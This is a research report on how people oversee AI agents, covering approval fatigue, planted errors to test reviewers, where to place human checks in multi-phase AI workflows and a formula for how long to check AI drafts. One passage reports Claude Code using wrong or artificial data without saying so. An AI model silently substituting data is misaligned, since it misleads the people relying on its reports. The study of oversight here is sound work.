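*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing the person all the changes together. It also recommends enforcing breaks, rotating people between tasks, and automating any check that needs no human judgement.

The evidence that fewer requests improve detection is indirect. The drop from 17% to 5% suggests that people do better before they have answered 50 prompts, but Anthropic did not compare them with testers who were given fewer prompts. The drawback of fewer requests is that each one covers more material and arrives later, when an early mistake takes more work to correct.

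Filtering and batching both reduce the number of approval decisions, but only filtering makes dangerous actions less rare among those a person reviews. Suppose an agent sends 1,000 requests, one of them dangerous. If a filter removes 900 harmless ones, the person has to find one dangerous request among 100. If the agent instead groups the same actions into batches of ten, the person makes only 100 decisions but still has to find one dangerous action among 1,000. However, a filter may let the dangerous action through without review, a risk that batching doesn't add.

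Letting people take back an approval may be an easier fix. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search (2007)* found that people respond faster when targets are rare, and that many misses happen because they respond too soon. People could catch those mistakes when they had a chance to correct their last answer. The county could hold each approval for an hour before the next phase begins. The delay would help an engineer who realises a moment too late that she saw something odd, but not one who never noticed the problem.

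#### Planted errors that keep reviewers alert

If people miss errors because they expect none, a supervisor can plant some for them to find. Becker and colleagues asked students to look for a letter T among shapes like an L, with a T in only 10% of displays. In one block of trials, they mixed in 50 extra displays that always contained a T and showed the student afterwards where it was. Students found the T more often in the ordinary displays, and false alarms did not increase. In a later experiment with two kinds of target and eye tracking, the hit rate rose from 68.0% to 75.6%.

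The benefit depended on what the researchers planted. When students had to look for both T and O but every planted target was a T, they got no better at finding an O. Eye tracking indicated that planted targets drew people's eyes to similar-looking shapes, without making them inspect more of the display. A county that planted only wrong numbers in its flood plans might therefore train its engineer to look for wrong numbers without making her more likely to notice a missing option or a slanted criterion. It would have to plant examples of every kind of error it feared, including kinds it had not yet seen the system make.

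Planting targets also takes a lot of the reviewer's time. The experiment added 50 displays to 250 real ones, so students spent a sixth of their trials on targets the researchers already knew about. An earlier experiment inserted bursts of frequent targets with feedback, which increased false alarms as well as detections, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. For a planning team, a false alarm means reopening work that was sound. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection beyond what an existing safeguard, the use of two screeners, achieved.

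Airports already check screeners' attention by projecting a false gun or explosive into the image of a passenger's bag and telling the screener afterwards that it was a test. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must take remedial training. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes planting errors in the work that people review when they supervise AI agents, and giving those who miss the errors a break or retraining. It warns that this amounts to workplace surveillance, that an employer could reuse the results to evaluate staff, and that people may learn to score well on the test without supervising any better.

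Planting errors to test reviewers suits a department that reviews hundreds of products better than a county with one flood plan. The county's engineer can learn little about her detection rate from a single planted error, though even one might remind her that errors exist.

#### A judgement before seeing the AI's

Another remedy is to have the person decide before seeing the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this online with 199 people in *To Trust or to Think*. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to swap the ingredient highest in carbohydrates for something similar in flavour. A simulated AI, which identified the right ingredient 75% of the time, suggested replacements with explanations.

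Some people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation at once, in some cases with a warning when the AI was unsure. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think. Depending on the design, they had to make an initial decision before seeing the AI's answer, wait 30 seconds for it, or click to see it. Results for these three designs did not differ significantly, so the figures below combine them.

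| | No AI | AI answer shown at once | Designs meant to make people think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| Picked the right ingredient over all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The thinking designs more than tripled the share of right answers on questions where the AI was wrong, but people using them still did far worse on those questions than people who had no AI. Across all questions, the designs made almost no difference, which suggests that participants who resisted bad advice also made slightly less use of good advice. That tradeoff may be worthwhile for a county that worries most about one disastrous error, but it may not be for routine work.

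Although the thinking designs helped, people rated them as more complex, and Buçinca and colleagues found that people tended to do worst with the systems they trusted and preferred when the advice was wrong. A company that chose its approval screen by user satisfaction could end up with the one that helped reviewers catch the fewest errors. On the full task, which required picking both the right ingredient to replace and the right replacement, only people who enjoy effortful thinking improved significantly when the AI was wrong.

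The experiment took about 15 minutes and had only 26 short questions, so it can't show whether the habit persists over months of use. It also compared the three designs with instant advice, and did not show that deciding first works better than waiting. Still, the county engineer could apply the idea with little effort by writing down a rough peak flow before she opens the evidence file, as AlgorithmWatch's official lists stakeholders before opening the chatbot.

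#### Stating reasons before approving

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, recommends recording one's own view in advance. It also proposes that when the stakes are high, the software ask the person a question at the moment of approval, such as what assumption the approval rests on or what evidence would change their mind. To answer, the engineer would have to name the peak flow, which might make her wonder where the figure came from.

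The proposal comes from a position paper with no new experiment. The meal study gives it some support, because both methods interrupt quick acceptance, but participants in that study never had to write down a reason. Someone who has already decided to approve can easily think of one. After 50 requests, the engineer might paste in the same sentence each time, much as Bainbridge's operators could fill in a log without noticing the numbers.

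Researchers could test this directly and fairly easily by repeating the permission-prompt experiment with the question added for half the testers. They would record how many dangerous commands each half stopped, how many harmless ones they refused and how long they took. They could also randomly assign some testers to get the question only at high-stakes prompts and others to get it at every prompt, which would show whether the question becomes less effective with repetition.

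## Which phases repay a human check

If people approve requests less carefully as they receive more of them, the county engineer may do better with one thorough check than with five quick ones. The size of the benefit depends on how often each phase goes wrong and what share of the errors she catches.

### How errors add up over five phases

Suppose each of the flood plan's five phases has a 95% chance of being free of consequential errors, regardless of what happens in the other four. The chance that all five are free of them is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, so nearly one plan in four would contain at least one consequential error.

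Suppose the engineer checks every phase but catches only 13.6% of the errors, the share of dangerous commands that testers stopped in Anthropic's permission experiment. The chance of an uncaught error in each phase falls from 5% to 4.3%, and the plan is sound 80% of the time. If she instead checks only the brief but catches 90% of its errors, the plan is sound 81% of the time.

| Phases checked | Share of errors each check catches | Chance that the plan is sound |
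|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 77% |
| All five | 13.6% | 80% |
| All five | 29% | 83% |
| Brief only | 29% | 79% |
| Brief only | 90% | 81% |

The single check of the brief beats five weak checks only because it catches so many errors. It would have to catch about 69% of the errors to match them, and the medical journal's reviewers found 29% of the major errors in the first paper they read. Five checks at that rate would beat even a perfect check of the brief, because checking the brief does nothing about errors in the other four phases.

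This calculation doesn't favour the first phase. A check that catches 90% of the errors in the final recommendation also gives 81%. As with single claims, the value of a check depends on the chance of an error multiplied by her chance of catching it. If the option list is wrong 20% of the time and she catches 30% of its errors, checking it removes six percentage points of risk. Checking a brief that is wrong 5% of the time removes only 4.5 points, even if she catches 90% of its errors.

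The calculation assumes that the engineer corrects every error she finds and never introduces new ones. It also assumes the phases are independent, which they are not.

### When later phases inherit an error

A brief that measures benefit by property value affects the option list, the critique and the recommendation. If 95% now means the chance that a phase adds no new error, the plan is still sound 77% of the time without checks. But the engineer has more than one chance to notice an error from an earlier phase.

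She could notice the slanted criterion in any of the five products. If she had a fresh 13.6% chance each time, five checks would catch 52% of the errors in the brief, and the plan would be sound 85% of the time. That is better than the single 90% check of the brief. But someone who finds the criterion normal on Monday will probably find it normal on Thursday. If she never catches later what she missed the first time, the chance of a sound plan drops back to 80%.

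Errors also become easier or harder to see as the work proceeds. The evidence file shows the outdated peak flow next to the date of its source, but the recommendation gives a levee height based on that flow and omits the date. The $12 million for pumps is easier to check later, because nobody can compare it with the total until the system has written one.

An early correction also saves work, because the system has fewer products to redo.

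### Seven ways to place human input in a research system

*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compares human input at different points in a full workflow. The system turns a research idea into a machine-learning paper in 23 stages covering discovery, experiments and writing. Three agents argue over the hypotheses before the experiments, and another three argue over the results. When an experiment fails, the system repairs it or goes back to the hypotheses. It also checks the paper's numbers and citations.

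The comparison covered ten topics, with one run per topic in each of seven modes. A finished paper needed a score of at least 5 out of 10 to be accepted.

| Mode | Stages with human input | Topics with a valid paper | Mean score | Papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Auto | None | 8 | 4.03 | 2 |
| Gate-Only | Literature screening, experiment design, final quality review | 10 | 5.03 | 5 |
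| CoPilot | The same three, plus hypotheses, result analysis and draft | 8 | 7.27 | 7 |
| Thorough | Eight stages at phase boundaries | 7 | 4.86 | 3 |
| Step-by-Step | All 23 | 10 | 5.19 | 5 |
| Pre-Experiment | Literature screening, hypotheses, experiment design | 8 | 4.28 | 3 |
| Post-Experiment | Result analysis, draft, final quality review | 6 | 5.08 | 3 |

Liu and colleagues report that 87.5% of valid papers were accepted under CoPilot, 50% under Step-by-Step and 25% under Full-Auto. They conclude that targeted input at important decisions works better than full autonomy or approval at every stage.

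#### Nobody was actually checking

A script supplied the "human" input, with no live person involved, and every mode that covered a given stage received the same guidance there. The experiment therefore measures how much good advice helps at each stage, assuming someone can give it. It can't show whether a facilitator would notice the problem.

A script gave the approvals, and scripts don't get tired, so approval fatigue can't explain why Step-by-Step did worse than CoPilot. Step-by-Step covered all six of CoPilot's main stages and added others, where the script mostly just approved. According to Liu and colleagues, approvals at unimportant stages add noise without information. That may be true, but it is odd that an approval with no content would lower a paper's score by two points.

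Luck could also explain why CoPilot and Step-by-Step differed by two accepted papers. In a separate test, the researchers ran the fully automatic mode three times per topic and kept the best result. This raised its mean score to 5.62, above every mode in the table except CoPilot. When repeated runs vary that much, a difference of two papers is weak evidence that either mode is better.

The scores are also doubtful. They appear to come from a model inside the system, the quality gate at stage 20, because the paper's case study labels its scores that way. Gate-Only, CoPilot, Step-by-Step and Post-Experiment had scripted input at that gate and each averaged above 5, while Full-Auto and Pre-Experiment had none there and each averaged below 4.3. Guidance at the gate may have raised the scores more than it improved the papers.

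A second comparison avoids part of this problem. On 25 topics, two AI graders judged the code, the experiments and the analysis against a detailed list of criteria, and human experts graded a subset. CoPilot scored 0.648 out of 1 and Full-Auto scored 0.596. Most of CoPilot's gain came from better analysis of the results. Scripted advice still helped, but much less than the rise from 4.03 to 7.27 suggests.

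#### Early input against late input

Human input before the experiments and human input after them each led to three accepted papers out of ten, compared with two when there was no input. Input after the experiments had the higher acceptance rate, 50% against 37.5%, only because fewer of those runs produced a valid paper.

Early advice made experiments feasible, on one topic by cutting a design from 240 combinations of conditions to 60. But a feasible experiment can still lead to a paper that claims too much. Late advice brought the claims into line with the results, though it couldn't make up for results that the experiments had failed to produce. Across all modes, 13 runs produced no valid paper, and 11 of these failed at the drafting stage, mostly because of earlier problems such as missing software or an overambitious design.

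CoPilot combined both kinds of advice and got seven papers accepted, more than the results of the two half-modes would suggest. With ten topics and a questionable grader, this only weakly suggests that early and late checks fix different problems. The same is plausible for the flood plan, where the engineer could add buy-outs to the option list early so that the system can analyse them, then read the recommendation late to stop it from claiming that the levee protects everyone.

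One topic, on methods for testing a model with little data, gives an example of useful advice. The automatic run reported that eight methods all had exactly zero error in their estimates. The system's number check accepted these results because they were real measurements, but they made the comparison worthless. In the guided run, the script told the system to make sure the methods gave different results. The guided run's paper scored 8.0, and the automatic run's scored 4.0. A person at that checkpoint would have had to come up with the instruction themselves.

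#### The framing phase is missing

None of the selective modes has a fixed checkpoint in the first two stages, where the system sets its goal and breaks the problem down. The user has already supplied the research idea by then. "Early" input in this study therefore means advice about literature, hypotheses and experiments, and the results don't show whether the engineer should check her brief.

The closest evidence on framing is one researcher's account, *Applying an Agentic Coding Tool for Improving Published Algorithm Implementations* (Suwannik, 2026). Suwannik asked Claude Code to beat the published results of eleven algorithms. In at least one case, the paper's own method did worse than an older one listed beside it, so "outperform the reported results" could mean beating either method, and the mix-up became apparent only later. In other cases, Claude used the wrong data files or artificial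 data without saying so. Suwannik concludes that people still need to specify the task precisely and verify the results, which puts the human work at the start and the end. The study had no comparison group, and nobody independently checked the claimed improvements.

#### Letting uncertainty trigger the pause

CoPilot can also stop outside its six fixed stages. A mechanism called SmartPause estimates the system's uncertainty at each stage and asks the researcher when that uncertainty passes a threshold. The threshold adapts to the researcher's past decisions, so the system pauses more often at stages where the researcher often overrules it and goes ahead without asking where the researcher nearly always approves.

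This saves attention if approval means the work was good. But if the engineer has started approving work out of fatigue, the evidence file does need her review, and her approvals could teach SmartPause that it never does. Liu and colleagues removed several other parts of their system to see what each contributed, but did not test SmartPause separately.

### A system that managed without guidance

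In *Harnessing Agents for Autonomous Research and Human-in-the-Loop Refinement*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) found less benefit from human input. Their system, PaperClaw, starts from a field of study, proposes hypotheses and tests them one by one. After each round, it checks whether there is enough evidence for a paper. A person can step in at any point, and the system then reruns only the affected parts.

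A paper from a guided run and one from an autonomous run tied at 7.0 out of 10 according to the text, but the results table gives the autonomous paper 6.5. The guided paper did better mainly on clarity, at 8.0 against 7.1, and the two scored equally on soundness and experimental rigour. The papers were on different topics, and the judge was again a model, Claude, although it did not know which system had written each paper.

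A third paper, from an autonomous run that stalled before producing any results, scored 3.0. Ye and colleagues infer that human steering mainly rescues the weakest runs. This is plausible, but they don't report rerunning the stalled project with human guidance, so they haven't shown that a person would have rescued it.

If they are right, the engineer should look first for signs that a phase has failed outright, such as an evidence file with no local gauge records. She could do that in minutes. She would not find the outdated peak flow this way, because a wrong number doesn't stop the workflow from running normally.

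Ye and colleagues also had Claude score example papers from AutoResearchClaw, and it gave them 4.3 overall. CoPilot's papers averaged 7.27 in the other study. The two studies scored different papers, but the gap is still a reason not to compare scores from different model judges.

### People who edited good plans

The results are less favorable with live participants. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people recruited online worked through six simulated errands with an assistant built on GPT-3.5, which first wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plan, correct the assistant's actions during execution, do both, or do neither.

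The table shows how often the errands ended correctly, for all six together and for three that went very differently.

| What participants could do | All errands | Currency exchange | Alarm | Trip to Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% | 0% | 95% | 6% |
| Edit the plan | 47% | 10% | 75% | 3% |
| Correct the actions | 53% | 0% | 89% | 23% |
| Both | 56% | 13% | 82% | 22% |

The overall differences are small enough to be chance. They also hide opposite effects in individual errands.

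The currency errand required two exchanges, but the plan put both into one step. The assistant performed only one action per step, so it never made the second exchange. Participants could fix the plan by splitting the step in two, and this was the only errand where editing improved the average plan. Even so, at least 87% of attempts at this errand failed.

The plans for the alarm, a flight booking and the trip initially had the top score of 5 out of 5. After editing, their average quality fell to between 4.3 and 4.8, depending on the errand and the group. In the alarm errand, this also led to significantly more failures. The trip failed despite a sound plan because the assistant often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who watched it work could correct the choice.

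Participants were poor at telling which plans needed their intervention. The plan for booking a television repair was flawed, yet at least 90% of those who could not edit it trusted it. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". Those who took part in planning were less confident in the plan but were no better at separating good plans from bad ones.

The earlier arithmetic assumed that checks do no damage, but a check can also spoil sound work. In a phase with a 5% error rate, a check that catches 13.6% of errors removes 0.68 percentage points of risk, so it does more harm than good if it spoils more than about 0.7% of sound products. For a check that catches 90% of errors, that threshold is about 4.7%. As AI systems make fewer errors, a careless edit becomes more likely to change something that was right.

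The county engineer will probably do less damage than these participants, who may have done much of theirs because they had just learned an unfamiliar plan format. She knows about floods, and current models are far more capable than GPT-3.5. Her changes to the county's criteria may also simply express what she wants, whereas an errand has a correct outcome. But she could replace a correct cost estimate with an outdated one she remembers. She can reduce that risk by asking the system why it chose a figure before she changes it, which the participants could not do while editing their plans.

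He and colleagues suggest letting people fix the plan and its execution together. In their experiment, someone who noticed halfway through that a step was missing could not go back and add it. They also propose a trial run in which the assistant plans and acts in a simulation, so the person sees the consequences before deciding where to intervene. The county could similarly let the system draft all five products quickly, then return to the brief after seeing the draft recommendation.

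### What experts miss when they judge an idea early

The case for checking early assumes that a person can judge early work. Research ideas are a good way to test this assumption, because experts can rate an idea before anyone tries it and again after seeing the results.

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out ideas about how to prompt language models. Experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated the other 24. The researchers received their ideas at random within topics they preferred and spent an average of 103 hours on each. They could adjust details such as the choice of data but not the method itself. Then 58 expert reviewers scored the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from.

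Before the work began, a different set of reviews rated the AI ideas higher overall, at 5.38 out of 10 against 4.60 for the human ideas. Afterwards the AI ideas averaged 3.41 and the human ideas 3.97. The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more, by about two points compared with 0.6. The human ideas' final lead was not significant when each project was counted once, so the study shows that the early reviews overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones, but it doesn't show that the human ideas were better.

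Early scores were also a weak guide to which projects would do well. The AI ideas that seemed most exciting at first tended to end up slightly less exciting than the others.

The reviewers' comments explain part of the drop. Early reviewers often wrote that an idea would be good if the experiments worked, then scored it as if they would. They seldom mentioned missing comparisons, unsuitable measures or the resources needed to run the method. Reviewers of the finished projects raised all of these. Some AI ideas also included studies with native speakers or other experts, which impressed the early reviewers but were too slow and expensive to carry out. Excluding the six ideas affected did not change the result.

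An engineer who chooses among six flood options from a one-paragraph description of each is in a similar position. A levee sounds effective, but its effect on the town downstream and the cost of its pumps emerge only when somebody works out the details. If she rejects buy-outs before then because they sound unpopular, she may discard the best option on a rating that means little.

The reviewers in this study scored the ideas they were given, and nobody asked them which ideas were missing. The engineer can see that the list omits buy-outs without predicting how well they would work. An early check can therefore be useful for adding options even when it is bad for ranking them. She could keep two or three options until the critique and choose then, which takes little extra work when an AI system does the analysis.

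Reviewers can also still spot early mistakes at the end, as the experts did in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, but a bad choice caught that late can take a lot of work to reverse.

### Whether late corrections really cost more

Software engineers have long argued that early checks save money. Barry Boehm, who studied software economics in the 1970s and 1980s, reported that fixing an error in the requirements of a large system could cost up to 100 times more after delivery than at the start. For small projects, he put the ratio at around four or five.

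Menzies, Nichols and colleagues tested the general claim on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 and found no consistent or substantial rise in the effort needed to fix a problem when teams left it for a later phase. The projects followed a disciplined method with frequent reviews, which may have kept late repairs small. The result doesn't disprove Boehm's figures for large systems after delivery, but it means the county can't assume that every postponed check will make repairs a hundred times harder.

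Redoing work takes less human effort when an AI runs the project, because the machine does most of it. *Autonomous Research Project Management as an Agent Skill* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes a research project that an agent completed in 13 hours 52 minutes with four human interventions. The agent first finished a study on artificial data. A person then told it to use real data, which sent it back to the hypothesis stage. The second pass took 6 hours 6 minutes, 44% of the total.

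That is a large share of the project, and the person only had to give the instruction. A full AutoResearchClaw run costs roughly $3 to $15 in model use, so the county could rerun all five phases many times for less than the price of one engineer's working day. But Chen and colleagues describe a single project, and nobody ran the same study with the instruction to use real data given from the start, so we don't know how much time it would have saved.

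Reading the AI's work takes more effort than rerunning it. If the engineer changes the brief after checking the evidence and the options, the new versions may contain new errors that her earlier checks don't cover. Software that marks exactly what changed would help, although changing a criterion could alter nearly every page.

The cost of fixing an error rises steeply after the workflow ends, once contractors have built the levee. Boehm's warning about delivered systems applies much better to that point than to the move from the option list to the critique. On cost alone, the engineer has a strong reason to finish her checks before the vote and a weaker one to make them in the first phase.

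### Automating the analysis or the choice

Research on older kinds of automation suggests that choosing among options is one place to keep a person involved. In 2014, Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, based on the four functions that Parasuraman and colleagues had distinguished. As machines took over more of a task, people generally performed better and had less work while everything ran normally. But when the automation failed, they performed worse and knew less about what was going on.

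The harm was most likely when automation selected an action as well as analysing information. An operator who is shown only a forecast has to keep thinking about the situation to decide what to do, but can stop if the machine also picks the response.

In the county's case, that boundary falls between the critique, which covers the strengths and weaknesses of six options, and the recommendation of the levee. If the engineer had to choose an option before seeing the system's choice, she would have to work through the critique, and she might then ask what happened to the objection about the town downstream. The benefit may be modest, as it was when Buçinca and colleagues made people think before accepting an AI's answer.

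The experiments in the meta-analysis involved tasks such as monitoring and controlling equipment, where a failure, unlike an error in a report, needs a quick response. Jamieson and Skraaning's caution about such models in complex systems also applies here. The meta-analysis compares how much of the task people did themselves, not how well they checked finished work. The meta-analysis therefore gives the engineer a reason to make the choice herself, but she would still be choosing from the options and numbers from the earlier phases.

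### An experiment that compares the phases

So far, studies have varied where scripted advice enters a workflow or have let live people work on short errands. Researchers could combine the two by planting one consequential error in a flood plan and having a live facilitator check a single output, either the one where the error starts or a later one that contains it.

Each group would check for an error planted in one of the five phases, looking at the product of that phase or a later one, which gives 15 combinations. People could check for a slanted criterion in the brief at any of the five phases, but for a cost missing from the recommendation only in the recommendation itself. Another five groups, one for each phase, would check sound products to show how much good work people spoil. Everyone would get one hour. The workflow would then rerun the later phases from the corrected product,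 and experts who didn't know which group a plan came from would look for the planted error and any new ones.

With about 93 people per group, the researchers would have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 30% detection rate from a 50% one at the usual 5% significance threshold. Twenty groups would require about 1,860 one-hour sessions. Facilitators could each take several sessions on different plans, but the researchers would then need more sessions in total, because one person's results tend to be similar.

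The most useful comparisons would measure how often facilitators catch the same error at different phases. If they caught the outdated peak flow far more often in the evidence file than in the recommendation, the engineer should check for it in the evidence file. If they caught a slanted criterion more often after seeing which homes it left unprotected, she should return to the brief late, even if that means a rerun. The researchers should also record how long facilitators need to recheck everything that changed, since the machine can't do that part of a late correction for them.

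## How long a check should take

Once the county engineer starts checking the brief, she has to decide when to stop. Another ten minutes might reveal the slanted criterion, or might only make her surer of what she has already read. Lijo (2026) proposes a formula for when to stop in the preprint *Counting the Bandages*. Lijo, an independent researcher who works on AI software, prepared it with substantial help from Anthropic's Claude.

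The mathematics comes from search theory, which Bernard Koopman developed for the US Navy in the 1940s. He studied how a searcher should divide limited time among the places where something might be. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026) cites later work in the field on the searches for the lost submarine Scorpion and the wreck of Air France Flight 447. Lijo treats an AI-written draft as a single place where an error may be.

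### What the next minute of checking is worth

The formula needs four quantities:

- *q*, the chance that the draft contains an error that matters;
- *k*, the average number of minutes it takes to find the error if there is one;
- *R*, the minutes it takes to repair an error she finds;
- *c*, the minutes an error costs later if she misses it.

Lijo assumes that the engineer is equally likely to find the error in any minute of looking, as long as she hasn't already found it. Her chance of finding it within *V* minutes is then 1 − e^(−*V*/*k*), where e is about 2.718. If *k* is five minutes, she has a 63% chance after five minutes, 86% after ten and 95% after fifteen.

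If she doesn't check at all, she can expect to lose *qc* minutes on average. Checking costs her *V* minutes, but whenever she finds an error she pays *R* instead of *c*. Her expected total is therefore

*V* + *qc* − *q*(*c* − *R*)(1 − e^(−*V*/*k*)).

At the start, each minute of checking saves *q*(*c* − *R*)/*k* minutes on average. That is the chance of an error (*q*), times the chance of finding it in that minute (roughly 1/*k*), times the minutes she saves by finding it (*c* − *R*). Later minutes save less, because she has probably already found any error she was going to find. She should stop when another minute of checking would save less than a minute.

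Sometimes even the first minute isn't worth it. This happens when *q* is below a threshold of *k*/(*c* − *R*), and then she should skip the check. Above the threshold, the best checking time is

*k* × ln(*q* ÷ threshold).

The natural logarithm, ln, appears because the value of another minute of checking shrinks by a factor of e every *k* minutes. The logarithm is the number of these reductions needed to bring that value down to one minute.

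### Sixteen minutes for the brief, five for the recommendation

Suppose the brief and the recommendation each have a 5% chance of containing an error, and that the engineer needs five minutes on average to find it and ten to repair it. If she misses an error in the brief, it adds 2,400 minutes (40 hours) of work, because her team has to recheck everything built on it. A missed drafting error in the recommendation adds 300 minutes (five hours). These inputs are all illustrative, since no study has measured them for a flood plan, and the evidence that early errors take more work to fix late is mixed.

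| | Error in the brief | Drafting error in the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Cost if she misses it | 2,400 minutes | 300 minutes |
| Threshold for checking | 0.21% | 1.7% |
| Best checking time | 16 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Share of errors she catches | 96% | 66% |
| Chance that an error escapes | 0.21% | 1.7% |
| Expected total cost without a check | 120 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Expected total cost with the best check | 21 minutes | 11 minutes |

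An error in the brief wastes eight times as much work but justifies a check only about three times as long. Doubling the loss from a missed error adds about three and a half minutes to the check. Even if a mistake wasted 10,000 hours of work, the formula would give less than 45 minutes. A check that short makes sense for so large a loss only if she really would find the error in five minutes on average.

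Five minutes is plausible for a one-page brief but not for a 40-page recommendation, which takes longer than that just to read. If she needed an hour on average to find the drafting error, the first minute of checking would save only about 15 seconds. She should then skip the check unless a missed error would waste more than about 1,210 minutes, or 20 hours. The advice for the recommendation depends less on the formula than on how easily she can find the error. If the system printed the pump costs beside the total in the summary, the check could become worthwhile.

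### Why a better AI system can let through as many errors

Above the threshold, the chance that an error goes undetected equals the threshold, which doesn't depend on *q*. If the AI system improves, the engineer can spend less time checking, but she misses just as many errors.

| Chance of an error in the brief | Best checking time | Share of errors she catches | Chance that an error escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
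| 20% | 23 minutes | 99% | 0.21% |
| 5% | 16 minutes | 96% | 0.21% |
| 0.5% | 4 minutes | 58% | 0.21% |
| 0.1% | None | 0% | 0.1% |

When errors become rarer, a minute of checking is less likely to find one, so a person who wants to save time stops earlier. Because she checks for less time, the number of errors that get through stays exactly the same until the system is so reliable that she stops checking. After that, further improvement reduces the number that get through.

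The engineer can let fewer errors through while she is still checking by making them easier to find. Suppose links from each criterion to the households it affects cut her average time to find an error from five minutes to two and a half. The best length for a check of the brief would fall from 16 minutes to about 10, and the share of briefs with an error she missed would fall by half.

The exact cancellation depends on how errors turn up during a search. When Lijo made the chance of finding an error fall or rise as the search went on, the escape rate no longer stayed constant. The escape rate also changes if the reader stops at the first error. With a threshold of 0.85%, errors then escape in 0.84% of drafts when 2% of drafts contain an error, and in 0.60% when 30% do. Nobody has yet tested with human reviewers whether a better system leaves the number of escaped errors unchanged.

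### The price of trusting the system too much

The engineer will stop checking too soon if she thinks the system is more reliable than it is. Suppose 5% of briefs contain an error but she believes 0.5% do. She checks each brief for about four minutes instead of 16 and misses errors in 2.1% of briefs, ten times as often as she otherwise would. She can see that she saves nearly 12 minutes per brief, but the extra errors waste about 45 minutes per brief on average, mostly later and perhaps for somebody else. The net loss is 33.5 minutes per brief.

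In general, a person who underestimates the error rate by a factor of *m* loses *k*(*m* − 1 − ln *m*) minutes, as long as she still does some checking. The formula also covers overestimates, where *m* is less than 1. If she overestimates the error rate tenfold, she spends 27 minutes on the brief and loses only about seven. When she is unsure how reliable the system is, she therefore loses less time by assuming that it is less reliable than it looks.

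Lijo proves a weaker version of this result for any pattern of finding errors. Someone who overestimates the system never checks longer than someone who judges it correctly, and never lets fewer errors through. He points out that the consultants who did worse with GPT-4 also worked faster, as this result predicts. But the consultants had little to lose in an experiment, so they might have checked just as little if they had known how unreliable the model was on that task.

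### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo tested the effect of over-trust on an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, with no human participants. The model reviewed short financial briefs that gave the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies. Each brief was either correct or contained one planted wrong figure, such as a number from an earlier period. The model could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups covered everything.

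The instructions counted each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours. By that count, a full check saves time when more than 4.5% of briefs contain an error. In one comparison, 30% of the 40 briefs had a wrong figure. Lijo told the reviewer the true rate for one set of reviews and said it was 3% for a second set of reviews of the same briefs.

The reviewer let no wrong figures through with the true rate, but with the false rate it let one through in nine of the 40 briefs (22.5%). It also made about seven fewer lookups per brief, and none in 29 of the 40. Based on the time values in the instructions, the skipped lookups saved an average of 21 minutes per brief but led to an average loss of 135 minutes per brief later.

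Telling the model to treat claims about past reliability as unverified barely helped. Lijo added that instruction to a third set of 40 reviews, which also included the false rate. In 26 of them, the model called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing. Wrong figures still got through in 17.5% of the briefs. Across all three sets, the model corrected every wrong figure whose source it looked up.

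The reviewer did not follow the formula closely. It checked more when Lijo stated a higher error rate, but it made either no lookups or all nine in 96% of those reviews, whereas under the formula the amount of checking would rise gradually. No errors escaped when it made all nine lookups, because it had then checked every figure. The test therefore couldn't show whether escaped errors stay constant as a system improves.

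We can infer little about the engineer from these results. The model was given the costs in its instructions and did the arithmetic as told, while she has to estimate the costs herself. She may also get tired, or distrust a claim that a system is 97% reliable. The experiment used one model and one kind of task, and every error was planted. Lijo had planned to compare the planted errors with natural ones, but the AI drafter made none in 140 briefs.

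### How many clean audits before checking can stop

An engineer may stop checking once she has shown that the error rate is below the threshold. She does this by auditing finished drafts, which means examining each one thoroughly enough to find any error in it. If every audited draft is clean, the number of audits she needs for 95% confidence is about 3 divided by the threshold. The 3 is approximately the natural logarithm of 20, because at 95% confidence a system right at the threshold would have a 1-in-20 chance of passing every audit.

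She would need about 1,430 clean audits for the brief, with its threshold of 0.21%, and about 170 for drafting errors in the recommendation. A county that writes one flood plan will reach neither number. A state agency or software company that handles thousands of similar plans might reach them, although plans for a coastal city would be weak evidence about a river county.

If the auditors caught only 29% of errors, as the medical journal's reviewers did with major errors in the first paper they reviewed, the county would need about 4,900 clean audits of briefs instead of 1,430. A new version of the AI system could make different mistakes, so the county would have to start counting again.

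When the stakes are lower, the number of clean audits needed before a reviewer can safely stop is manageable. In Lijo's experiment, that number was about 67, and the drafter produced more than double that, with 140 correct briefs. He notes that counting the briefs as independent audits is generous, since they covered only 20 sets of company accounts.

### How review time limits the time saved

In practice, experts take longer to judge AI work than the short checks the formula recommends. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) tested models on tasks that professionals in 44 occupations had drawn from their own work. On the 220 published tasks, experts needed an average of 404 minutes to do the work and 109 minutes to assess a model's version. The graders were comparing several versions, so a simple review might be quicker.

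GPT-5 finished about 90 times faster than the expert, but that figure leaves out the review. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore calculated what happens if an expert reviews the model's work and redoes the whole task whenever it is unsatisfactory. They counted the work as satisfactory when graders preferred it to a human expert's version, which happened 39% of the time. The expected time is

4.5 minutes for the model + 109 for the review + 61% of 404 for redoing the work.

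That comes to about 360 minutes, so the expert works only 1.12 times as fast as without AI. If she keeps asking the model for new versions until one is good enough, she works 1.39 times as fast. With GPT-4o, an older model that won 12.5% of comparisons, she would have been slower than without AI.

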